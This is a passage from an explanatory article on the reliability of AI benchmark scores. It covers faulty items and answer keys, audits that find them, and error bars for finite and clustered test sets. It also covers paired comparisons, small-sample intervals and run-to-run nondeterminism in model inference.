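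Lax tests push scores up by accepting wrong solutions. OpenAI's agents found that incomplete fixes could pass on 4.1% of the tasks, and its engineers put the figure at 9.4%. If a wrong solution passes with probability $a$, the observed score is $p+a(1-p)$. With $a=0.05$, a true 50% becomes 52.5% and a true 98% becomes 98.1%, so weaker AI models benefit more because they submit more wrong solutions. The errors from strict and lax tests can cancel out in the total score, but measuring each one still requires an audit.

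### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Expert review is slow, so several groups have used AI models' answers to look for faulty items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, assume that a benchmark measures a single ability. A more able model should then be more likely to answer each item correctly, so success on one item should correlate with success on the others. If an item correlates negatively with the others, strong models tend to fail it where weak ones succeed, and a wrong key is a likely reason.

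Truong and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks and had experts review the 50 most suspicious items in each. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 were faulty. In GSM8K they found 16 bad questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Some of the faults were in the marking; for example, the marking program accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". The method works better with a larger and more varied set of models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

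It also cannot detect a faulty item that every AI model fails or every AI model passes, because there is no variation to correlate. It therefore misses a wrong key with $g=0$ for all AI models, the most damaging case in the formula.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, ranked six AI models by ability, collected 20 answers from each to every item, and flagged items on which success rates fell as ability rose by more than chance would explain. The results depended on the models used, with 3.8% of GSM8K flagged using one family and 28.1% using a mixed group. On GPQA, the method flagged about half of the questions or more with every group, which seems too high to be a defect rate. Hu and colleagues treat the flags as a guide for reviewers, not as proof of a fault.

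*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares auditing eight benchmarks from their questions alone with auditing them using AI models' attempts as well. An auditing program that was also given the attempts found more major faults on nearly all of the benchmarks.

### Does cleaning flatter the AI models?

Most of these audits focus on items that AI models failed, which may bias the cleaned benchmark. Reviewers may remove faulty items that lowered scores but leave in faulty items that raised them. If hard items are more often faulty, the remaining items will also be easier on average.

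For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit 308 apparent errors by AI models across six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the marking and only 19 to the model. On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

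But the physicists had reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, and they removed 86 of the benchmark's 202 questions. Dropping 86 questions with a score of zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%, so the increase doesn't show that the model would have solved sound versions of those questions. Ansari and colleagues reply that in many cases the model's solution was correct and the reference answer was wrong, which makes the removal fair for those questions.

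Their results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, answer the objection better. The physicists checked every question, regardless of how the AI model had answered it. They repaired 29, removed one, and used the same marking procedure before and after. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and Claude Fable 5's from 53.5% to 85.2%. Selective removal can't explain gains of that size. Some repairs may have made a problem easier by stating an assumption, although the physicists tried to add only what a unique answer required.

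*AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) also recommends pairing each repaired item with its old version, preserving topic coverage, and retesting every AI model. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the items that AI models passed, as Northcutt and colleagues did with the unflagged photographs. The repairs need checking too. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice items, was used to check AI models' rewrites of flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. It detected new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

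## Error bars for a finite set of items, 2024 to 2026

Benchmark scores would still have sampling error even if every answer key were correct. The statistical methods for handling it are decades old, but AI researchers were slow to use them. Chandrahas cites a 2018 survey showing that language-processing papers routinely ignored or misapplied significance tests, and a 2020 study showing that many test sets were too small to support the differences researchers claimed.

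In November 2024 Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, published a short paper collecting the formulas that AI testers need to calculate error bars. The formulas were already standard in other sciences, but Miller adapted them to benchmark data and recommended how to report the results. Later benchmark papers cite him for their error bars, and most of his critics also start from his formulas.

### One score

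Suppose each item is scored 1 or 0 and an AI model's true accuracy is $p$. A randomly drawn item then scores 1 with probability $p$, at a distance of $1-p$ from the mean, and 0 with probability $1-p$, at a distance of $p$. The average squared distance is $p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent items divides this variance by $n$, so the standard error of the score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

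with the observed score standing in for the unknown $p$. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. A 95% confidence interval is therefore the score plus or minus $1.96\times SE$.

A score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of 2.0 points and a margin of 4.0 points. A score of 80% on 30 items, the size of the AIME 2026 test, has a margin of 14 points. When an AI model answers each item once, the formula already includes both run-to-run variance and the variance from the benchmark makers' choice of items.

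### Two AI models on the same items

The imaginary successor scored 73% against its predecessor's 70%. If all anyone knows is the two percentages, the variances add:

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}=\sqrt{2.05^2+1.99^2}\approx 2.9\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.6 to +8.6 points, so the data are compatible with a successor that is slightly worse.

This calculation treats the two AI models as if they had sat different exams. In fact both answered the same 500 items, and a set that happened to be easy would have raised both scores. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores on each item and calculating the standard error of those differences. An equivalent formula uses the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' item scores:

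$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With $\rho=0.6$, the standard error falls from 2.9 to 1.8 points, and the only extra requirement is keeping the item-level results. The interval is now −0.5 to +6.5 points, which still includes zero, so the developer's announcement remains unproven.

There is a quick way to get nearly the same number. Count the items on which exactly one of the two AI models was right, take the square root, and divide by the number of items in the benchmark. Every row below describes a successor that gained 15 items overall:

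| Items gained | Items lost | Correlation | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.8 points | +1.5 to +4.5 |
| 48 | 33 | 0.60 | 1.8 points | −0.5 to +6.5 |
| 80 | 65 | 0.29 | 2.4 points | −1.7 to +7.7 |
| 110 | 95 | 0.00 | 2.9 points | −2.6 to +8.6 |

A 3-point gap on 500 items becomes significant at a correlation of about 0.71, but real pairs of AI models often have a lower correlation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs across many benchmarks. Wang found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about as large as the ordinary standard error of one score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. By this rule of thumb, two AI models near 70% on SWE-bench Verified need to be about 4 points apart for the gap to be significant with a single run of each. On HumanEval,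 which has 164 programming problems, Wang puts the required gap at 8 points with pairing and 11 without.

Pairing can also change which model looks better across several benchmarks. In a fictional example by Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on MATH but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. The other model wins on two of the three benchmarks. But MATH has 5,000 items, and the first model's lead there has a paired standard error of only 0.7 points, while its two deficits are too small to distinguish from noise.

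However, each correlation is specific to a pair of AI models, so a leaderboard with one error bar per model can't show it. To account for it when comparing two models, readers need item-level results, but many developers publish only averages. Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests on MMLU for this reason, so his count of three unresolved gaps between neighbouring models is an upper limit.

### Items that come in groups

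All of these formulas assume independent items. Reading-comprehension tests include several questions about the same passage, and an AI model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. MGSM translates the same 250 questions into several languages, making 2,500 items. The translations add information, but less than new questions would.

Miller's correction, which he takes from the social sciences, is the clustered standard error:

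$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s)$$

Here $s_{ic}$ is the score on item $i$ in group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average. Each product is positive when two items from the same group both score above average or both below. If the items in a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. If the items in a group always have the same score, each group counts as a single observation.

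In Anthropic's results, the correction raised the standard error on the reading test DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and they gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM and rose by a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models had given confidence intervals for reading tests without this correction, and Miller thinks those intervals are probably too narrow.

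Ignoring the groups can make error bars much too narrow, as a later experiment showed. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) used GSM-Symbolic, which turns each grade-school word problem into a template and fills in different names and numbers. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on repeated draws of 100 problems, taken either from 100 templates or as ten variants of each of ten templates. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about equally wide, so the share of intervals containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

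Survey statisticians predict this loss with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. It equals $1+(m-1)\rho$ for groups of $m$ items with a correlation $\rho$ between items in the same group. For the GSM-Symbolic templates, $\rho$ was about 0.74. For the 12 code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, it was about 0.034, but the groups are large. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the repositories, the factor would be about 2.4, and the 4-point margin on a score of 70% would grow to about 6 points for a claim about coding tasks from any similar repository. The real tasks are spread unevenly, which makes the factor larger. In a paired comparison, some of this extra error cancels if both AI models score low on the same repositories.

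Clustered methods also need enough groups. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories and resampled whole repositories, the resulting interval contained the true score only 53% of the time. With one repository it never did, because a single repository gives no information about how much repositories differ. Qiu instead proposes estimating $\rho$ from earlier results and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. With $\rho$ estimated from ten other systems' public SWE-bench results, the interval contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time. Because $\rho$ varies between AI systems, this estimate suits a typical system better than an unusual one.

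### How many items a test needs

A tester can also run the calculation backwards before building a benchmark. Suppose a true gap $\delta$ should show up as significant 80% of the time (the test's power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. If $V$ is the variance of the item-by-item differences, the number of independent items required is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

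For the imaginary pair, with a correlation of 0.6, $V$ is about 0.163, and detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,420 items with pairing and about 3,550 without. Detecting a 1-point gap takes nine times as many, close to 13,000 even with pairing. With its 500 items, the developer could reliably detect only gaps of about 5 points or more.

In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. He states a correlation of 0.5, but the variance he uses, 1/9, corresponds to a correlation of 1/3; with 0.5, the example would require about 730 items. More importantly, the example assumes that the tester can read off each AI model's exact probability of answering correctly, which works for some multiple-choice tests but not for a model that reasons at length before answering. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, the example requires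 about 3,600 items. A benchmark the size of GPQA-Diamond, with 198 items, is enough to detect a gap of about 13 points with one answer per item. Testers can lower both numbers by collecting repeated answers to each item.

Few benchmarks for difficult tasks are near this size, because experts have to write and check every item. The MathArena platform, which tests AI models on recent mathematics competitions and research problems, uses proof-based contests with 6 to 12 problems. Its paper, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), states that these contests can be used to track the field's progress but not to compare AI models reliably.

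### When the normal approximation fails

The formula for the interval is also unreliable on small tests. If an AI model answers all 30 items correctly, $p(1-p)$ is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero, even though 30 correct answers can't establish that the model is perfect. If it answers 29 correctly, the interval extends above 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that testers should drop the normal approximation, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items with a known true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. The 95% normal interval did so 92.5% of the time at 100 items and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap also did badly, because if a model answers all 30 items on a test correctly, every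 resample is also all correct and the interval has zero width.

They recommend two alternatives for a single score. The Wilson interval, from 1927, asks which true accuracies would make the observed score unsurprising, and uses the standard error each of those accuracies would imply. The other alternative is Bayesian. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. After $S$ correct answers out of $N$, the probabilities for the true accuracy follow a Beta distribution:

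$$\theta \mid \text{data}\sim\text{Beta}(1+S,\;1+N-S)$$

The middle 95% of this distribution is the credible interval. To the nearest point, it agrees with the Wilson interval in all of these cases:

| Result | Normal interval | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 66% to 94% | 63% to 90% |
| 29 of 30 | 90% to 103% | 83% to 99% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 350 of 500 | 66% to 74% | 66% to 74% |

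Bayesian methods have a clearer advantage in more complicated designs. For grouped items, Bowyer and colleagues give each group its own accuracy $\theta_t$, drawn from $\text{Beta}(d\theta,\,d(1-\theta))$, where $\theta$ is the AI model's overall accuracy and $d$ controls how closely the groups resemble each other. Both are estimated from the data. In the simulations, only this method's intervals had the right coverage at every test size, while intervals from clustered standard errors had too little coverage on small tests. For paired comparisons, their statistical model gives each item two hidden, correlated values, one per AI model, and counts an answer as correct if its value is above zero.

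The output can also be easier to use than a significance test because it includes the probability that one AI model is better than the other. If all accuracies were equally likely beforehand, a model that scores 73% on 500 items has about an 85% probability of being better than one that scores 70% when their scores are not paired by item, and about 95% when they are paired and have a correlation of 0.6.

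The simulations are somewhat biased toward the Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that their method assumes, which almost guaranteed good average coverage. But they also ran simulations in which most AI models were very good or very bad, and the Bayesian intervals' coverage was still generally at least as good as that of the normal intervals, and often better. The objection to normal intervals therefore holds for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. With 500 items and a score of 70%, the choice of formula makes almost no difference, and ignoring groups or pairing causes far larger errors.

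### Is a fixed benchmark a sample?

A more basic dispute is whether the error bar should describe benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, NIST's two quantities. For an AI model that always gives the same answers and scores 70% on 500 items, the standard error is zero for benchmark accuracy and 2 points for generalized accuracy.

The argument for treating the items as fixed is that it requires fewer assumptions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) estimates accuracy on a fixed bank of questions, so it needs no assumptions about where the questions came from. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of how chance affects leaderboards, resamples the tasks to measure uncertainty but warns that released tasks may not be a random sample of the tasks people care about.

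Wang argues that testers must still count sampling error, because people use benchmarks to judge an underlying ability. In his example, two AI models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other gets 52, and which questions each gets right is random. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, the second is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order. He allows exceptions where the items themselves are the goal, such as a driving test with published questions or a famous open problem. He also criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing their confidence intervals on run-to-run variance alone.

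Keller and colleagues at NIST show that the ordinary standard error is valid for accuracy on the wider population of items but too large for accuracy on the fixed items. MathArena treats its problems as fixed, runs each AI model four times on every problem, and pools all the answers as if they were independent. To check this method, *Beyond Benchmarks* simulated 1,000 reruns for each combination of AI model and benchmark, keeping the problems the same. The pooled normal interval contained the true average 96.0% of the time, and the Wilson interval contained it 98.8% of the time.

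Bowyer and colleagues found Wilson intervals better, but they tested something different, so their results don't necessarily contradict these. When an AI model scores 80% over four runs of a 30-problem exam, MathArena's margin of error is about 7 points, which applies to a rerun of the same 30 problems. For another 30 problems of the same kind, the margin would be between 7 and 14 points, depending on how consistently the model answers each problem.

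A forecaster needs the wider interval. Even that is a minimum, because it leaves out the error from an unrepresentative choice of items. Adding more items of the same kind cannot reduce that error.

### What developers and evaluators show

Error bars became more common in 2025 and 2026, but they do not all show the same quantity. Arawjo found in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that when AI companies and evaluators plot error bars at all, the bars usually extend one standard error in each direction. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does.

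How to interpret overlap also depends on the length of the bars. If two bars of one standard error just touch and the scores are independent, equally good AI models would show a gap at least that large about 16% of the time by chance. If two 95% intervals just touch, the chance is about 0.6%. One-standard-error bars can therefore be separate without establishing a difference, and models may still differ when their 95% intervals overlap. A paired comparison, item by item, usually gives stronger evidence than either kind of bar suggests.

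Labels on error bars are often missing or vague. According to Arawjo, Google DeepMind reported accuracy plus or minus standard errors for a mathematics system, while Scale AI, a company that runs leaderboards, called its margins only a "range". Epoch AI labelled its bars as standard errors in two views of its data. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, was the only organisation he found that plotted 95% confidence intervals. Anthropic described some of its bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", without saying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, that method resamples the attempts at each problem but keeps the same problems, so it leaves out sampling error.

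Some score gaps are so large that these details don't matter. The software company Vellum reports that Anthropic gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work done in a command line. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Claude Opus 5 scored 29.0%, a gap more than three times its standard error even without pairing. The 2.3-point gap between Claude Fable 5 (24.7%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (22.4%) is well within the noise. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a small drop in accuracy on factual questions as "within error bars". The meaning of that phrase depends on whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval.

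*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills, follows Miller in treating its 1,000 tasks as a sample from a larger population. It reports 95% intervals, but these leave out errors by the AI judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses the bootstrap to identify which AI models are statistically indistinguishable from the top one. It compares each model's interval separately, which ignores the pairing of scores on the same task, so a paired analysis might separate some of these models. *SOTA or Luck?* keeps the pairing by resampling each task together with every AI model's score on it.

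Official guidance has moved more slowly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the number of items affects statistical power and that evaluators can check this with a power analysis. It does not cover how to interpret results.

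## Repeating the same test, 2025 to 2026

Run-to-run variance became hard to ignore in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had started a wave of research on reasoning models, and many papers measured progress on the 30 problems of the AIME'24 exam, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. These models may write thousands of words of reasoning for a problem, and a second attempt may reason differently and reach a different answer.

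### Why the answers differ

Most of the variation is deliberate, because at temperatures above zero the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. At temperature zero, known as greedy decoding, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but it often doesn't.

The reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI models commonly run in a number format called BF16, which keeps fewer than three decimal digits.

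Such tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a second run with the same prompt, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the software picked "have" instead of "know", and the two answers diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues ran four small AI models at temperature zero on 12 hardware set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of requests the software handles together). They compared BF16 with FP32, a format with about seven decimal digits. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the 12 set-ups, in points:

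| AI model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

An AI model with an independent 50% chance of solving each of 30 problems would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Twelve set-ups are too few to estimate the 9.15-point standard deviation very precisely, but greedy decoding clearly did not make this model's score repeatable. FP32 made it nearly repeatable but took about twice the memory and running time.

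Yuan and colleagues suggested that the order of the additions depends on the timing of parallel computations inside the processor. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, disputes this. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results. The order changes because the software splits its sums differently for different batch sizes, to keep the processor busy. On a public service, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending requests, which a tester cannot see or control.

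Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B for 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

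LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running AI models, adopted the method. The method makes results repeatable on one machine, but other hardware or another number format can still change them. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) proposes a correction that takes little computation and makes answers from different number formats more similar, but doesn't guarantee that they match. Testers who reach an AI model through a company's servers can't install either fix, so they have to measure the variation.

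### What K answers per item can and cannot do

Let $p_i$ be the probability that an AI model answers item $i$ correctly, and suppose a tester collects $K$ independent answers to each of $n$ items. The average for one item varies for two reasons. First, $p_i$ itself differs between items, with variance $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. Second, a single answer to item $i$ has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, and averaging $K$ answers divides this by $K$. The two parts add up, and averaging over $n$ items divides the total by $n$:

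$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p)+\frac{\text{mean of }p_i(1-p_i)}{K}\right)$$

Miller gives this formula, and *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) derives the same one from a hierarchical model. Adding items shrinks both parts, but adding answers per item shrinks only the second.

Suppose the older of the two imaginary AI models, which scored 70% on 500 items, has a 0.9 chance of answering each item correctly in one half of the test and a 0.5 chance in the other half. Every $p_i$ is 0.2 away from the mean of 0.7, so the variance between items is 0.04. The variance within items is 0.09 for the easy half and 0.25 for the hard half, which averages 0.17. With one answer per item, the standard error is $\sqrt{(0.04+0.17)/500}$, or 2.05 points.

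| Answers per item | Spread of the average on the same 500 items | Standard error for all similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84 points | 2.05 points |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.07 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.89 |

The middle column leaves out the variance between items, because the items stay the same. It is the right figure for judging whether another laboratory would reproduce the score. With a spread of 1.84 points, two single runs of this AI model would differ by 3 points or more about a quarter of the time. The right-hand column is for judging how good the AI model is at this kind of task, and repeating the test cannot reduce its figure below 0.89 points.

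A single run can't show how the error divides into within-item and between-item parts. An AI model that always gets the same 350 of 500 items right scores 70% with a standard error of 2.05 points, and repeating the test would not reduce that error. If the model instead had a 0.7 chance of getting each item right, ten answers per item would cut the error to 0.65 points. A tester needs at least two answers to some of the items to tell these cases apart. Miller advises raising $K$, the number of answers per item, until the within-item part is small compared with the between-item part. In his example, with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and even unlimited answers cut it by only two thirds.

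Treating 500 items with ten answers each as 5,000 independent results understates the standard error. The ordinary formula gives 0.65 points, when the correct figure for similar items is 1.07. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case of repeats at temperature zero. If the software were fully deterministic, counting ten identical runs as independent would cut the error bar to about a third without adding any information. The same paper notes that in fall 2025 Artificial Analysis ran the 30 problems of AIME 2025 ten times but the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro only once. That is a sensible use of computing time for reproducible scores, though the ten runs still cover only 30 problems.

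Repetition can help even more in a comparison, because pairing by item removes much of the between-item variance. Suppose the successor is 3 points more likely to get each item right, with chances of 0.93 and 0.53. The standard error of the gap is 2.6 points with one run of each AI model and 0.8 with ten, so ten runs are enough to make the 3-point gap clear. This is the best case, because the improvement is the same on every item. If it varied between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, ten runs would leave a standard error of 1.2 points, and more runs could never bring it below 0.9. Wang likewise expects pairing to help most where run-to-run variance is larger than the error from the choice of items.

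### Small mathematics exams

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on three mathematics tests, changing only the seed, the number that starts the software's random draws. They give the standard deviations as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, since independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation much above 9 points.

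Their later results, with ten runs per AI model, are easier to use. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The ordinary formula gives a single run a standard error of 8.3 points, so the choice of problems must account for about 6.7 ($4.8^2+6.7^2\approx8.3^2$). Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Ten runs reduce the rerun error from 4.8 to 1.5 points, which is enough for many comparisons on this exam. But they only reduce the standard error from 8.3 to 6.9 points for a claim about competition mathematics in general. On the 2025 exam, the same AI model averaged 22.3% over ten runs.

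A small number of runs can mislead even on a fixed exam. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model that its developers tested repeatedly on AIME 2025, and warns that two sets of five runs may give different impressions of the model's performance.

Hochlehnert and colleagues used their ten-run averages to check recent claims about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct answers. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on several tests. In the new runs, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for the original. The standard error of such a difference is 2 to 3 points, so none of these gains can be distinguished from noise. DeepScaleR, trained from the same starting model, reached 37.0%, a gain of more than three standard errors. It also gained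 8 points on the 2025 exam.

When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same AI models on five computer clusters, average AIME'24 scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each average covers ten runs, as their standard procedure implies, chance alone would typically produce a gap of 4 or 5 points between the highest and lowest of the five averages. The 8-point gap is therefore weak evidence that hardware affects scores, and the 6-point gap is almost none.

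The same check applies to an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who averaged 16 random runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on each of six set-ups. In BF16, the averages had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which they attribute largely to numerical precision. But the same model's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 points in the ten runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so random sampling alone should give averages of 16 runs a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Rounding therefore probably adds little noise for a tester who samples at a normal temperature and averages many runs. Yuan and colleagues recommend this approach when there is enough computing power, and FP32 for anyone who relies on a single greedy run.

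### Thirty runs and fifty answers

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated every test 30 times. The tests covered six tasks, from programming to writing sonnets, with 12 AI models and ten strategies, such as having a model vote among several answers or search through partial solutions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the best strategy beat the runner-up in only 77% of paired runs. In a similar comparison of two models, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%.

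A win rate of 77% is expected if the true gap is about equal to the run-to-run standard deviation and the scores are roughly normally distributed. With ten runs of each strategy, the better one would have the higher average about 99% of the time, so the order on these particular questions is easy to establish with repeated runs, but not with one.

Another result in *ReasonBENCH* seems to contradict this. When Potamitis and colleagues divided up the variance of all individual answers, differences between repeats accounted for only 0.6% of it in the comparison of AI models and 1.2% in the comparison of strategies. That share appears to cover only shifts that raise or lower the scores of a whole run. Chance variation in single answers would fall into the unexplained remainder, about a quarter of the total.

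Clearer prompts and better answer extraction raised the average scores but did not reduce the spread. Making the AI models reason for longer mainly raised the cost. On a number puzzle called Game of 24, giving the search strategies a perfect checker for their partial solutions did make the results more consistent.

Zhang and colleagues had four AI models each answer every item on four benchmarks 50 times. The repeats reduced the standard error more on some benchmarks than on others. For Ministral 8B on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about stories, it fell from 1.82 points with one answer per item to 0.91 with 50. For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, it fell only from 0.56 to 0.45, because that model got most questions either right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time.

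Their results also allow a test of the formula itself. It predicts how far single runs should spread, and the best and worst of 50 runs should lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart. The table compares that prediction with the gap they observed, in points:

| AI model | GSM8K, predicted | GSM8K, observed | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
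| Ministral 8B | 3.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1 | 18.6 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The formula works almost perfectly for Qwen and Ministral but fails badly for both Llama models. Independent answers cannot produce an 18.6-point gap on 1,319 questions, so something, possibly a technical fault in a few runs, must have changed many answers at once. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion, and it makes error bars that assume independent answers too short.

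Repeated answers can also help find label errors. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K questions on which Llama 3.1 70B gave consistent answers that were wrong according to the answer key. They found 18, of which 8 were mislabelled or ambiguous.

### Why a lower temperature is not a cure

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise from random sampling, because this changes the AI model's behaviour and can turn some of the variance into a kind that averaging can't reduce.

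Suppose the 500 items in the worked example are true-or-false questions with one-word answers. At temperature zero, the AI model always answers correctly on the 250 items it had a 0.9 chance of getting right. The 250 items with a 0.5 chance are near-ties between true and false, and the model gives each one the same answer on every run. If half of those answers are right, the score becomes 75% instead of 70%. The run-to-run variance is gone, but the standard error for similar items is 1.94 points no matter how many times the tester repeats the run. Ten repeats at the original temperature would have reduced it to 1.07 points.

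Even at temperature zero, an AI model's answer to an item may change between runs when two options are nearly tied. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, notes that the variation left at temperature zero comes from the few items with such near-ties.

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling has raised some scores and lowered others. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% on MuSR with greedy decoding but averaged 29.0% at a temperature of 0.7. Ministral 8B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 39.7% with greedy decoding to 36.3% with sampling. No single correction could therefore convert one kind of score into the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw average accuracy change by as much as 15 points between temperatures of 0 and 1, and higher temperatures usually gave better peak scores.

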